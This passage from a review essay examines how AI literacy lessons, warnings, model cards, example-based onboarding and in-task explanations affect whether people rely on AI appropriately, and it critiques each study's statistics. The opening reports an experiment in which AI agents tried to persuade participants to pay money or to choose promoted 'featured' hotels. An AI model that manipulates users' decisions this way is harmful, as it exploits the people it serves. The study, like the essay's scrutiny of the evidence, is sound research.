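Each of the 274 participants then talked to an AI agent that tried to influence a decision. One agent asked for donations to the charity Save the Children, another asked for money for no particular cause, and a third recommended hotels and promoted some of them as "featured". Across the three scenarios, the odds that a participant went along with the agent were 42% lower after the game (p = 0.045). In the control group, 32.4% paid the agent that had no cause, and 42% lower odds would correspond to about 22%. The 95% interval runs from 4% to 65% lower odds, so the true effect could be close to nothing or much larger.

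People who become more resistant to an AI do not necessarily get better at judging when to rely on it. Fan and colleagues acknowledge that the game seems to have reduced compliance with the charity and the hotel agent too, and that some people may have turned down a hotel that suited them. The payments give faint signs of better judgement. Among participants who paid, those who had played the game offered more to the charity than the control group did ($72 versus $63 on average) and less to the agent without a cause ($43 versus $61). However, participants knew that no real money would leave their accounts.

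It is also unclear which belief caused the effect. The game included material on emotional appeals and manipulation, so players learned about persuasion as well as training. Trust in AI fell by similar amounts in both groups. Players rated their own AI literacy higher than the control group did, but the ratings did not predict who would give in.

### Lessons that barely change what people know

People must learn something from a lesson on how AI works before that knowledge can improve how they rely on AI. In *Thinking Like a Scientist*, Zhao, Michal and colleagues (2025) gave 605 US adults an interactive tutorial, the same material as a plain document, or no tutorial. The material covered language models, diversity, fairness and how datasets reflect their makers' assumptions. Participants answered questions about realistic AI problems before and afterwards.

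On the dataset topic, scores rose from 53% to 67% in the interactive group, but they also rose from 46% to 58% among people who had received no tutorial, so the rise alone doesn't show that the tutorial worked. The second set of questions may have been easier, or the first may have made people think. Across all four topics, after adjustment for earlier scores, people without a tutorial scored about 4 percentage points lower than the interactive group, a difference that could be due to chance (p = 0.127). On language models, all three groups got worse in some respects.

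Zhao and colleagues conclude that interactive tutorials improve AI literacy, but their comparison with the untaught group supports a small benefit at most. Without that group, the whole 14-point rise would have looked like an effect of the teaching, and many evaluations of AI courses have no such group.

### Warnings can lower trust in the wrong answers

Warnings are easier to deliver than workshops, and some have worked. *Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations* (Puppart and Aru, 2025) reviews several. In a 2021 experiment by Chun-Wei Chiang and Ming Yin, people relied less on a model when it was wrong after reading a short warning that it does worse on unfamiliar data. A five-minute text that Morrill and Noetel tested in 2023 reduced both over-reliance and under-reliance.

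Puppart and Aru did not have the same success with their own text. They randomly assigned 36 Estonian students in their last year of school to read either a brief description of ChatGPT or a longer text. The longer text also explained that ChatGPT predicts the next piece of text, showed screenshots of its errors and gave tips for using it. Students spent about four minutes reading it. Both groups then saw ChatGPT's answers to eight mathematics puzzles and decided whether to use each answer. Half of the answers were wrong.

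| | Longer text | Brief description |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted a wrong answer | 48.7% | 55.9% |
| Rejected a right answer | 36.8% | 19.1% |
| Made the right choice overall | 57.2% | 62.5% |

The difference in the first row could easily be due to chance, but the difference in the second row probably isn't (p = 0.025). On balance, the students who had learned more about ChatGPT made slightly worse decisions about when to use it.

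The simplest explanation is still that the text lowered students' trust in ChatGPT generally. Puppart and Aru doubt this, because a general loss of trust should also have made students reject more wrong answers. But students did reject somewhat more of them, and a real difference of that size could easily go undetected in an experiment with 36 people. The text gave students a reason to doubt ChatGPT but no way to tell which answers to doubt. In the reliance rule, it lowered b for both right and wrong answers. Chiang and Yin's warning named a kind of case to watch for, which may be why it worked better.

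Across both groups, these students rejected a wrong answer from ChatGPT 69 times but then chose the right one only 22 times. That is 32%, compared with the 25% expected from picking at random among the four remaining options. A warning therefore does little for students who cannot solve the puzzle themselves, because they mostly replace ChatGPT's wrong answer with another wrong answer.

Some lessons try to correct what people believe about themselves instead of what they believe about AI. Someone who overestimates her own accuracy (a in the reliance rule) will reject advice she needs. A tutorial can help such people see their limits and use AI more appropriately, but it can make reliance worse among people who underestimate themselves.

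### Consultants who learned to write prompts

Teaching people about AI can also make them trust it when they shouldn't. *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (Dell'Acqua et al., 2023) reports an experiment with 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group. Some worked without AI, some with GPT-4, and some with GPT-4 after a short overview of how to write prompts. On tasks that suited GPT-4, the consultants who had it worked faster and produced better results.

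The researchers had also designed a business problem that GPT-4 tended to get wrong. The figures in a spreadsheet suggested one answer, but details in interview notes pointed to a different one. About 84% of the consultants without AI solved it, compared with 70% of those with GPT-4 and 60% of those who had also received the overview. The overview may have caused the lower score, but only about half of the consultants worked on this problem, in three groups of roughly 125, and a 10-point gap between groups of that size could be due to chance.

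If the effect is real, it might arise because a lesson on prompting corrects the belief that an AI's answers are equally good however one asks, but doesn't cover which problems the AI cannot solve. The lesson's advice usually works, so the consultant gets more useful answers and becomes more confident in the AI, even on problems it cannot solve.

Suppose a user is right 84% of the time on her own and loses nothing by doing the work herself. Before a lesson on AI, she thinks the AI is 80% accurate and rejects its answer. Afterwards, she thinks it is 90% accurate and accepts. On a problem the AI gets right half of the time, this lowers her chance of being right from 84% to 50%. She may also trust an answer more because she wrote the prompt carefully. She no longer has a vague prompt as an obvious reason to doubt the result, but the problem is no easier for the AI.

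The French workshop covered prompting too, but pupils also had to judge the answers they got. Practice in judging answers may matter more than advice on how to word prompts.

### Physicians with 20 hours of training

A few minutes of teaching, or even two hours, may be too little. Clinicians who know more about machine learning do seem to follow AI recommendations less often. Puppart and Aru cite a 2021 study by Maia Jacobs and colleagues in which clinicians who were "not at all familiar" with machine learning were seven times as likely to choose the treatment an AI recommended as those who were "extremely familiar". However, clinicians who have studied machine learning may differ from their colleagues in many other ways.

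In 2025, Ihsan Qazi and colleagues reported a randomized trial with 44 physicians in Pakistan. All of them had completed 20 hours of AI training, which covered what language models can do, how to prompt them and how to evaluate their output critically. Each physician diagnosed six written cases and could consult recommendations from GPT-4o. For half of the physicians, the researchers had planted errors in three of the six recommendations.

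Physicians who received the unaltered recommendations scored about 85% on average, and those who received the planted errors scored 73%. If the errors did not affect scores on the other three cases, scores on the affected cases were about 23 points lower. Wrong advice still lowered physicians' scores after 20 hours of training that included lessons on this danger.

Because every participant had received the training, the trial cannot show that it was useless. Untrained physicians might have lost 10 points or 40. A related trial by Qazi and colleagues has the same limitation. Its 60 physicians, who had all received similar training, scored 71% when they could use GPT-4o and 43% with conventional resources alone. Both trials randomized access to the AI's help, not the training. To measure what the training adds, researchers would have to give it to a random half of the physicians and plant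 errors in the AI's advice to all of them.

Together, the two trials explain why trained physicians might keep following the AI. In one trial, its help improved physicians' results by 28 points, and a physician who has seen it improve her diagnoses has good reason to rate it highly. She also needs to know when to stop following it, and she is unlikely to learn that about a particular model from a general course.

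### Documents about one system

A document about a particular system can teach people about it before they use it. In 2019, Margaret Mitchell and colleagues proposed that developers publish a "model card" with each machine-learning model, a short document stating what the model is for, how they tested it and how its accuracy varies between groups of people or conditions. Developers wrote these cards mainly for one another, but a card can also teach users where the system fails, which matters most for how they rely on it. Cards are also well suited to correcting beliefs that users carry over from other systems, because they can list how the systems differ.

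A card that gives only the AI's average accuracy would do little good, since the person in the worked example gained nothing from knowing it. Benchmark scores are even harder to use. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) points out that an everyday user cannot tell what a score of 85% on MMLU, a common test of knowledge, means for her own questions. The paper suggests plain reports of how a model is likely to behave, which could correct how people generalize from one answer to the next.

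Real cards vary widely in what they disclose, and developers have an interest in leaving out the worst results. Cards also go out of date. If an update changes where the AI makes errors, a user with the old card might be even slower to notice than one who learned the old pattern from experience, because the card still describes that pattern.

In *Exploring the Effects of Machine Learning Literacy Interventions on Laypeople's Reliance* (2022), Chun-Wei Chiang and Ming Yin varied whether a tutorial was interactive and whether it covered machine learning in general or the specific model people were about to use. An interactive tutorial about the specific model reduced over-reliance among participants who were good at the task, but no tutorial changed how weaker participants relied on the model. This fits the result of the Estonian puzzle study, where students who rejected a wrong answer seldom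 had a better one.

Some readers of the six-page document in the surveillance experiment found that even a good document takes practice to use. Users have to remember the relevant line when making a decision, and even having the information on the screen may not be enough. In *Misplaced Trust* (2020), people followed a model's wrong recommendation even though they could usually do the task without help, had information showing that the model was very unsure, and knew enough to understand that information. The researchers advise giving people a little relevant information instead of a lot. For a hospital model, that might mean showing one sentence about elderly patients when the patient is elderly.

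### Testing whether the teaching worked

The easiest way for teachers to find out whether a course has made people better at working with AI is to ask them. *Beyond AI Literacy* (Verí, 2026) cites a 2024 review which found that 13 of 16 AI literacy scales relied on self-ratings. For example, people might rate whether they agree that they are skilled at using AI in daily tasks.

Verí pooled three studies in which the same people rated their own AI literacy and took a test of AI knowledge. The correlation between self-ratings and test scores was 0.055 (95% interval −0.047 to 0.156). With a correlation that weak, the person who rates herself higher in a pair also scores higher on the test about 52% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. All three studies came from one research programme and used versions of the same questionnaire, the Meta AI Literacy Scale, so other scales may predict test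 scores better.

In *How to Assess AI Literacy*, Zhang, Xiao and colleagues (2026) also found that self-ratings had little to do with test scores. In their study, 288 Taiwanese teachers and trainee teachers rated themselves on 15 statements and answered 25 multiple-choice questions. For one question, they had to pick the classroom task for which a chatbot's "temperature", a setting that makes its output more varied, should be high. Some teachers overestimated themselves, some underestimated themselves, and others were about right. Placing people in classes by self-rating would therefore put some of them in the wrong one.

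This helps explain the puzzle about the role-playing game. Fan and colleagues measured literacy with a short form of the same Meta scale, so the ratings may have reflected how capable players felt rather than what they had learned. Pupils' ratings of their own understanding and use of AI at the French school were also unrelated to their scores on the science problems (a correlation of 0.01).

Tests with right and wrong answers are better, but they can still miss what matters at work. In *AI Literacy Assessment Revisited*, Bogart, Warrier and colleagues (2025) evaluated AI lessons within a US Navy robotics course. They began with an established test that included questions such as which of four research fields belongs to AI. Some questions were out of date. One rewarded a misconception by implying that people could still recognize an AI by its failure to understand irony.

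Bogart and colleagues replaced many of the questions for the second group of 13 trainees. Overall scores still did not reflect the training, and they did not broadly predict how well people did on practical tasks such as choosing and labelling data for a robot's vision system. In a third test, trainees were given situations and had to say what was wrong or what to do. In one, a model that predicts landing-gear failures was checked against engineers' vague repair reports. Scores on this test correlated strongly with scores on some of the practical tasks. With so few people, this finding is promising but tentative. Bogart and colleagues had also written these questions for the same competition as the practical tasks, which may have made the two more alike.

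Knowledge tests have some value. One test of generative AI knowledge that Verí reviews predicted students' performance on tasks with such a system better than their self-ratings did. Self-reports can also be informative, but asking people what they do may work better than asking how much they understand. In research by Lau and colleagues that Verí also describes, people who reported checking AI output more carefully were better at judging whether claims were true in a fact-checking task with a GPT model.

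Verí recommends measuring knowledge, checking and reliance separately. Nobody has yet tested whether these measures would place workers in the right training.

The largest gap concerns AI agents that can change files or run programs. None of the measures Verí reviewed fully tests whether a person can supervise such an agent, which includes giving it only the access the task needs, noticing when its plan no longer fits, and asking for evidence when it reports that the work is done.

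## Practice with the system and with examples of its errors

People can learn where an AI system fails by using it, but they learn slowly because errors are rare. Suppose an AI gets 80% of one kind of case wrong, and that kind makes up 2% of the work. A user would have to handle about 190 cases, on average, to encounter three of these failures. If she finds out the right answer only one time in ten, she would need nearly 1,900 cases to learn of three. Immediate feedback doesn't fully solve the problem, since participants in the trivia experiment still rated AI models too highly after seeing 16 sets of scores.

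A trainer can speed this up by choosing cases the system gets wrong and giving the right answers immediately. But the choice of cases, and even their order, affects what people conclude about the system.

### First impressions

Nourani, King and Ragan (2020), in *The Role of Domain Expertise in User Trust*, showed 116 people 40 photographs of insects and similar animals, each with a label that supposedly came from an AI. Nineteen labels were right and 21 were wrong. Some participants saw all the right labels first, and the others saw all the wrong ones first. Participants had to judge for themselves whether each label was right.

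Among people who had studied entomology for at least a year, trust depended on whether they saw the correct labels or the errors first. Those who saw the correct labels first began with high trust and lowered it as the errors appeared. Those who saw the errors first began with low trust, which barely recovered even though the last 19 labels were all correct. One of them noticed the improvement but found the earlier mistakes "too scandalous" to forgive. Of the 27 people who saw the errors first, only eight said their trust had risen, and five said it had fallen.

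People who knew little about insects overestimated the system's accuracy in either order. Most of them were studying computing subjects, so a technical education doesn't seem to stop people from over-trusting a system when they can't recognize its errors.

Participants had some reason for lasting distrust here, because the system was wrong more often than right. They also rated their trust without ever having to decide whether to rely on a label. A later experiment by Nourani, Roy and colleagues (2021), in *Anchoring Bias Affects Mental Model Formation and User Reliance*, measured performance. According to the survey *Towards Human-centered Design of Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2024), people who saw an AI's strengths early relied on it too much and made more errors, while those who saw its weaknesses early made fewer errors but underestimated it. A trainer who starts by showing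 only failures may therefore replace over-reliance with under-reliance.

### Choosing which examples to show

In *Teaching Humans When To Defer to a Classifier via Exemplars*, Mozannar, Satyanarayan and Sontag (2021) developed an algorithm that picks a small set of teaching examples. They assume that a person starts with some rule for when to let the AI answer, such as "whenever I'm unsure". Each example teaches her a lesson that she applies to similar cases. If a new case resembles several examples, she follows the lesson most of them support, giving more weight to the closest ones. If it resembles none, she uses her old rule.

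The algorithm then works as follows:

1. For each case with a known answer, compare the losses to expect from the person and from the AI. If the AI's is no higher, the lesson is "let the AI answer". Otherwise it is "answer yourself".
2. Try each case as a teaching example, with wider and narrower ranges of similar cases around it. Calculate how much the person's total loss would fall if she applied the lesson to the whole range.
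3. Add the example that reduces her loss most.
4. Repeat, allowing for what the earlier examples have already taught her, until the set is large enough.

Picking examples one at a time can miss the best combination, but Mozannar and colleagues prove a limit on how much this costs. Let L be the person's total loss after training. If all the cases in each range call for the same lesson, then

L(no examples) − L(chosen set) ≥ (1 − 1/e) × [L(no examples) − L(best set)].

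The chosen set achieves at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the improvement possible with that number of examples. The guarantee holds only for people whose learning fits the model.

To test this with real people, the researchers had 150 crowd workers answer questions about Wikipedia passages. Workers could press a button to let a simulated AI answer, which was always right on some topics, such as films or musicians, and always wrong on others. One group first practised on nine examples from the algorithm. For each, they answered the question, saw the right answer and the AI's answer, compared two contrasting cases, and wrote down a lesson. They could read their lessons during the 15 test questions that followed.

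These workers scored 58.2 out of 100 on average, compared with 57.6 for workers without any teaching. The comparison favored the untaught workers, because only they could see the AI's answer before deciding whether to use it.

Half of the taught workers wrote the right lessons and scored 62.8, compared with 53.5 for the other half. Some of the others generalized too far, for example by writing that the AI was good at questions about people when it was good at questions about musicians. More careful workers may simply have done better at both the lessons and the test.

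Even workers who had corrected their beliefs about the AI and written down the right lessons often let it answer at the wrong times. They scored only 53.4 on the questions they let it answer. The AI was either reliable or unreliable on each topic, so workers who followed their own notes would have scored close to 100 on the topics those notes covered.

### Finding where people rely on the AI wrongly

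In the 2021 method, workers had to work out the general lesson from each example, and half of them failed. Mozannar, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Effective Human-AI Teams via Learned Natural Language Rules and Onboarding*, therefore had software write the lessons. Their method looks for regions, which are groups of similar cases where people tend to make the wrong choice about using the AI:

1. Have people do the task alone and with the AI, and record when they use its answer.
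2. Convert each case into an embedding, a list of numbers that places similar cases close together.
3. Search for the region where a different choice, "use the AI" or "ignore the AI", would prevent the most errors. The region must be neither too small nor too large, and one choice should be right for most of its cases. Then search for the next region.
4. Give a language model examples from inside and outside the region and have it describe the difference.
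5. Find the outside case that fits the description best and the inside case that fits it worst. Add both to the examples and have the model rewrite the description. Repeat this step several times.

In one example, the region contained photographs of empty highways at night, but the first description did not mention that the roads were empty. The software then found a photograph of a busy city street at night that fitted the description too well, so the final version specified an "uncongested highway".

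Each region becomes a short lesson. The learner works through one case, with the AI's answer available, and finds out whether she and the AI were right. She then reads the region's description, the recommended choice, and how accurate people and the AI are there. At the end she repeats the lessons she got wrong.

Mozannar and colleagues tested the lessons on two tasks. In one, people decided whether a blurred photograph of a road contained a traffic light. In the other, they answered multiple-choice exam questions from MMLU with help from GPT-3.5. In some conditions, the screen also showed the recommended choice whenever a case fell into a known region.

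| Accuracy | Traffic lights | Exam questions |
|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 79.0% | 72.9% |
| Person alone | 78.5% | 52.8% |
| Person with AI | 77.2% | 75.0% |
| Person with AI, after lessons | 82.6% | 74.4% |
| Person with AI, after lessons and with recommendations | 79.9% | 73.7% |
| Person with AI, with recommendations only | 81.4% | 69.8% |

On the traffic-light task, the lessons raised accuracy by 5.4 points (p = 0.042), enough for the person and the AI together to beat either one alone. People also used the AI's answer more often after the lessons, on 25.5% of the photographs instead of 16.5%, so teaching people about an AI's errors doesn't have to make them avoid it.

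It is less clear that the descriptions caused the gain. Another group, which practised on examples with feedback but read no descriptions, reached 80.4%. Mozannar and colleagues point out that this was not significantly better than no lessons, but it was also only 2.2 points below the group with descriptions, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Much of the benefit may have come from practice with immediate feedback.

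The lessons made no difference on the exam questions, and recommendations without lessons may have done harm (p = 0.10). Mozannar and colleagues suggest that the lessons didn't help because GPT-3.5 was so much better than the participants at these questions. Its explanations also sometimes included statements of uncertainty, which already alerted people to some of the errors.

### Why lessons about a language model may fail

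Stringham, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right*, investigated the failure on the exam questions. They first checked whether a language model's errors form patterns worth teaching at all, using two measures for any group of questions:

coverage = the model's errors in the group ÷ all its errors

error ratio = wrong answers in the group ÷ right answers in the group

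A warning about the group prevents few mistakes if coverage is low, and it makes people reject mostly correct answers if the error ratio is low. Stringham and colleagues required an error ratio of at least 0.5, or at least one wrong answer for every two right ones.

Such patterns do exist. When school math problems were sorted by the skill they require, GPT-3.5 had five groups above this threshold, which contained 37.6% of its errors. The stronger GPT-4o had only one, which contained 11.2% of its errors. One pattern is easier to remember than five, but it covers a smaller share of the model's errors. If newer models continue this trend, lessons about broad kinds of failure will help learners less.

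Stringham and colleagues then tested whether software can describe the known patterns. They had another language model rate, from 1 to 5, how well each description matched the true pattern. The 2023 method never scored above 3.25. Giving GPT-4o all the wrong answers and asking what they had in common worked better in most cases, scoring up to 4.47. Vague or inaccurate descriptions may therefore have weakened the lessons.

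The third possibility was that the lessons had worked but the accuracy scores didn't show it. Someone may know that the AI will get a question wrong and still be unable to answer it. So the researchers asked 20 people only whether they would use the AI for each of 20 exam questions. The participants then studied the descriptions from the 2023 experiment and judged the same questions again. Eighteen became better at anticipating the AI's failures (p = 0.0009).

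The study had no untaught group, so part of the improvement may have come from participants judging the same questions twice. Their accuracy in anticipating failures rose from 13% to 87% on questions about global facts but fell from 50% to 8% on questions about machine learning. They seem to have applied some descriptions to questions that didn't fit them, so a lesson that corrects one misconception can create another.

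Stringham and colleagues argue that trainers should judge lessons by whether people can anticipate failures. This is a good test of what people have learned, but it cannot replace measuring the team's score. The same descriptions did not improve accuracy in the 2023 experiment, where people working alone got only about half of the questions right.

### Showing the warning when it applies

People don't have to remember a lesson if the software shows it beside the cases it concerns. Cabrera, Perer and Hong (2023) tested this in *Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior*, using "behavior descriptions", short statements about how a model performs on one group of cases. Developers often know a model's weaknesses but cannot easily fix them, because fixing one can cause others. They can at least tell users about them, and revise the descriptions when they release a new version.

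In the experiment, 225 participants detected fake hotel reviews, classified satellite images or identified birds. Each person judged 30 cases alone, with a simulated AI, or with the AI and descriptions of its behavior. The AI was right on 19 of 20 ordinary cases but on only three of ten from two difficult groups, such as two similar kinds of woodpecker. The descriptions appeared only for the difficult groups and included details such as how often the AI confused the two kinds of woodpecker.

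People who had the AI and the descriptions were more accurate than people working alone, by about 14 points on reviews and 8 points on birds. The AI without descriptions did not significantly improve accuracy on either task. On satellite images, neither kind of help made a difference, probably because people were already about 90% accurate.

In the bird task, people who had the AI but no descriptions did worse on the woodpeckers than they would have without the AI, because they accepted its mistakes. The descriptions removed this loss, since participants could tell the two birds apart once they knew they had to look.

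With the reviews, participants could not tell which answer was right, and the descriptions did not significantly improve their accuracy on the difficult groups. They could have done much better without even reading the reviews. A review is either real or fake, so if the AI is right on only 20% of a group, the opposite of its answer is right on 80%. Accepting the AI's answer on ordinary reviews and reversing it on the difficult ones would have got 26 of 30 right, compared with 22 for the AI alone. On average, participants with descriptions were less accurate than the AI alone. They apparently didn't think of reversing its answer when they read "The model is 20% accurate for this type of review", so a plain instruction to do so might have worked better.

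Cabrera and colleagues also conclude that the descriptions made people rely more on the AI for ordinary cases, perhaps because a warning on some cases implies that the rest are safe. This is plausible, but on those cases people who had the AI with descriptions did not differ significantly from people who had it without them. The descriptions also had no significant effect on how much people said they trusted the AI, so a survey about trust would not have shown the improvement.

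### Swapping roles with a robot

When a person and a machine act at the same time, the person needs to know what the machine will do next as well as when it is wrong. Human teams sometimes prepare for this by cross-training, in which members practise each other's jobs. *Human-Robot Cross-Training* (Nikolaidis and Shah, 2013) adapted the method for a person who places screws and a robot that drills them.

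Some people like to place all the screws before the robot starts drilling, while others want it to drill each one immediately. The robot begins with a plan that doesn't match the person's preference, and the two practise in a virtual environment. First, the person places screws and the robot drills. The software counts what the person does in each situation and uses the counts to estimate what she will do next. They then swap roles. Whenever the person drills, the software raises the value of drilling at that point, so the robot becomes more likely to do the same. The software then recalculates the robot's plan, and the cycle repeats.

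The researchers randomly assigned 36 participants to cross-training or to a standard method in which they kept their own role and rated each robot action as good, neutral or bad. Everyone then did the task with a real robot. After cross-training, 96% of the robot's planned actions matched what the person wanted, compared with 75% after the standard method. Participants who cross-trained also rated the robot as more trustworthy (4.05 versus 3.00 out of 5).

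To measure coordination, Nikolaidis and Shah compared the 20 participants who wanted to place the next screw while the robot drilled the last one:

| Average time | Cross-training | Rating the robot |
|---|---|---|
| Both moving at once | 5.4 seconds | 3.2 seconds |
| Person waiting | 7.2 seconds | 10.2 seconds |
| Robot waiting | 4.6 seconds | 9.2 seconds |

The paper describes the person's waiting time as 41% shorter, but these figures give a reduction of 29%. The other group waited 41% longer.

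These results cover team performance, which many studies of training don't measure, but they don't establish that people understood the robot better. The robot also learned during practice, and it learned more from cross-training, so the two groups ended up working with differently trained robots. A person who works with a well-adapted robot will wait less even if she has learned nothing about it. To separate the person's learning from the robot's, researchers would have to give both groups the same robot after its training had ended. The distinction matters for AI systems that don't learn during use, because only the person can adapt.

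### Practice in a simulator

Nikolaidis and Shah used a virtual environment because practising with a real robot can be too expensive, for example on an assembly line or in space. The advantage of cross-training lasted when people moved to the real robot, so at least some of the learning carried over. But both groups had practised virtually, so the experiment did not measure the simulator's contribution. In the surveillance experiment, the practice round made people more willing to let the agent set its own priorities but had no clear effect on scores.

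A simulator also lets trainers show rare failures more often. In the example at the start of this section, they could raise the share of difficult cases from 2% to 20%, and a learner would meet three failures in about 19 cases instead of 190. But she would get a false impression of the AI's overall accuracy. If the AI is right on 95% of the other cases, she would see it fail 20% of the time in training and only 6.5% of the time at work. Trainers should tell learners the real error rate, or learners may reject the AI's advice too often.

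### Predicting before checking

In predict-then-check practice, learners say what the system will do before they see it, as the pupils in the French workshop did.

Writing down a prediction first should be especially useful against beliefs carried over from earlier systems, because people often don't notice that they hold them. An engineer who watches the surveillance agent fly to the nearest target may find this unremarkable and never realize that she would have expected it to fly to the distant cluster. If she has to write "cluster" before she watches, she will notice the mistake, and a trainer can ask which earlier system gave her the idea.

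An engineer who thinks a chatbot's "90% sure" is a measured probability could predict how many of 20 answers with that label are correct, then count the correct ones.

Trainers need to choose cases on which the old and new systems differ. Where both behave alike, a belief carried over from the old system leads to a correct prediction, and the learner becomes more confident in that belief. The 2021 selection algorithm could help find suitable cases because it takes the learner's existing rule into account. For an AI expert, trainers could base that rule on the system she knows best. But the algorithm assumes that each lesson completely replaces the old rule for similar cases, and an expert with years of experience may not give up a belief after one counterexample.

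There is little evidence on people with technical training. Stringham and colleagues recruited doctoral students in language technology and their friends, so some of the 20 participants were AI experts. Those with graduate-level training in computer science improved by 0.11 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.20 for the rest. They may have needed the lessons less or been slower to accept them, or the difference may be due to chance in such a small group. The study also did not test predict-then-check practice itself, because every participant made predictions and received the lessons. To find out whether predicting helps AI experts, researchers could randomly assign half of them to predict a new system's behaviour and the other half only to watch it, then compare how well each group decides when to rely on it.

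## Matching the training to what the learner already knows

A lesson that helps a beginner can hinder someone who already has a working method. Educational psychologists call this the expertise reversal effect. It suggests that laypeople and AI experts may need different preparation for the same AI teammate. However, most of the evidence comes from school and technical subjects, where "expertise" means skill at a narrow task.

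### Why guidance can hinder people who know more

The usual explanation starts from working memory, which can hold only a few new items at once. According to Kalyuga's *Expertise Reversal Effect and Its Implications for Learner-Tailored Instruction* (2007), beginners without guidance use up this capacity searching for a method by trial and error. More skilled learners already have the method in long-term memory. If they get the guidance anyway, they have to compare it with what they know, which takes up capacity they could have used for the task.

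The standard evidence comes from experiments by Kalyuga and colleagues, who compared ways of teaching a technical skill to beginners, then trained the beginners intensively and compared the same methods again. In one experiment, trainees studied electrical wiring diagrams with or without written explanations. The table shows the advantage of the version with more guidance, in standard deviations.

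| More guidance compared with less | Beginners | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Wiring diagram with text or alone (fault-finding test) | +1.89 | −0.88 |
| Animated diagram with narration or diagram alone | +1.18 | −0.62 |
| Worked examples or exploring (equations for circuits) | +0.69 | −0.33 |

These experiments were small, but Kalyuga reviews similar results on other subjects. For example, fifth-grade pupils understood a text better when each difficult word had its definition directly above it, while university students did better with a glossary at the end.

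The reversal doesn't always appear. In a chemistry simulation, added pictures hindered students who knew more science when the material covered two properties of a gas, but helped everyone when it covered three. In *Rethinking pre-training* (2025), an experiment with 136 university students, Gorbunova, Kapuza and colleagues found that teaching key terms before a problem-solving task reduced unproductive mental load even for those who already knew more. Experts can also benefit from a display that hinders beginners. In *Visual Cue Interactions in AR-Guided Needle Insertion* (2026), a study without an AI teammate, one extra display made novices 28% slower at a simulated biopsy and experts 12% faster.

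AI experts don't necessarily need less training for a new AI system, because guidance is redundant only if the learner already knows its content. An engineer who mistakes a rule-based agent for one trained to maximize a score doesn't know how that agent chooses its targets, however much she knows about AI. A list of how the agent differs from the ones she knows would be more useful to her than a general lesson on machine learning, which would probably waste her time.

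Even a useful correction may take a learner some effort. Kalyuga cites the psychologist Richard Mayer's observation that a learner's existing knowledge can conflict with what a lesson presents. Such a conflict might help explain the AI experts' low quiz scores after familiarization in the surveillance experiment, although nobody has tested this explanation.

### Explanations while building a house

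Explanations can also be given during the work, when they compete with it for attention. They seem to help on average. In their 2026 meta-analysis, Vaccaro and colleagues found that people gained more from AI in experiments where it gave explanations (p = 0.002). But the benefit can depend on who receives them, as *The Utility of Explainable AI in Ad Hoc Human-Machine Teaming* (Paleja, Ghuy and colleagues, 2021) found in two experiments with the building game *Minecraft*.

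In the first, 48 people watched an AI agent and a human play together and answered questions about the agent every two minutes. They saw either no explanation, a short status message about the agent's current choice, or a decision tree (a branching chart of the conditions that led to that choice). Both kinds of explanation helped people understand how the agent made decisions, but only the decision tree significantly improved their predictions of what it would do next.

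In the second experiment, 30 people with at least 20 hours of *Minecraft* experience built a house from 89 objects. The agent could collect materials and craft some of the parts, but only the player could build. Each player first built the house alone and then three times with the agent, once with each kind of display. The researchers told players they were working with three different agents, but the program was the same each time.

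The solo building times fell into two clusters, so the researchers called the 17 faster players experts and the 13 slower ones novices. When working with the agent, novices finished faster with status messages than with no explanation. The decision tree did not speed them up, and they were significantly slower with it than with the status messages. Experts took longer with explanations than without. They were also slower when the display included the agent's guesses about what the player was doing as well as its own choices.

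The decision tree, which had given observers the best understanding of the agent, did not make either group of players faster. Players still rated the agent with the decision tree as more intelligent and a better teammate than the agent without explanations. A designer who asked only for players' opinions might have chosen the wrong display.

Paleja and colleagues designed the agent by hand to be cooperative. They suggest that experts could already anticipate what it would do, so reading about it only distracted them. This fits the expertise reversal effect, but the evidence is modest. The researchers split the players into experts and novices only after seeing their building times, and the reported test statistic for the experts' slowdown corresponds to a p-value of about 0.04.

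More importantly, these players were experts at *Minecraft*, not necessarily at AI. A machine-learning engineer who built slowly would have counted as a novice. The result therefore does not show that knowledge of AI makes explanations harmful.

Other task experts may need explanations because they reject too many correct suggestions. In *AI Knows Best?* (2025), 95 people, some of them experienced tutors, judged whether tutors had praised students appropriately. The experienced tutors often overrode correct suggestions from an AI. Written explanations reduced under-reliance but increased over-reliance, so they might help a tutor who rejects too much and harm someone who accepts too much. Overall, the explanations took up participants' time without significantly changing their performance.

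### A learned agent that announces its next step

The *Minecraft* agent followed hand-designed rules, which are easy to display. In *Evaluating XAI Support From A Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning Policy in Human-Agent Collaboration*, Fernandes and Sardinha (2026) tested explanations from an agent that had learned its behaviour. They had 38 people play *Overcooked* with the agent, which repeatedly chose small jobs, such as putting an onion in a pot. For some players, software turned these choices into short messages, shown on screen or spoken aloud. The others received no explanations.

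Most differences between the groups were not statistically significant:

| Measure | Comparison | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Average score | 125 without explanations, 114 with | 0.136 |
| Improvement per session | 4.6 points without, 9.3 with | 0.087 |
| Average score by type of message | 113 with text, 116 with speech | 0.745 |

The two types of message also did not differ significantly in how much workload players reported.

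Based on the averages and rates of improvement, players who got explanations appear to have started about 18 points behind those who didn't, and were still about 4 points behind in the fourth and last session. Fernandes and Sardinha suggest that explanations may help people adapt to the agent faster, but these players may have improved faster because they got used to messages that had distracted them at first. Most participants were experienced gamers, so the experiment also can't show whether beginners would have benefited.

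Spoken explanations significantly weakened players' sense of a bond with the agent (p = 0.003). On a seven-point scale, players who heard explanations rated the bond at 3.2, compared with 4.3 for those who read them and 4.7 for those who had none. Fernandes and Sardinha think this happened because the agent chose its job afresh at every moment and could abandon one it had just announced. One player who read the messages noticed that the agent "kept saying it was going to do A and then did B or ...".

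If this is right, the messages encouraged a misconception. Each one accurately reported the agent's current choice, but players could easily take it as a promise, as they would from a human teammate. One sentence of training beforehand might have prevented this: "The agent tells you its current choice, which it may change a moment later."

### Does experience with AI change the effect?

None of these three experiments compared AI experts with laypeople. Truss, Schmitt and Feuerriegel (2026) come closer to this comparison in *Can AI Help Explain AI?*. They showed 128 people recruited online seven charts of the kind data scientists use to see which inputs influenced a model's predictions. Participants saw each chart once alone and once with a text explanation written by GPT-5.6 Sol. The text raised their average rating of their own understanding from 3.61 to 3.96 out of 5, and their trust in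 the predictions from 3.76 to 4.01.

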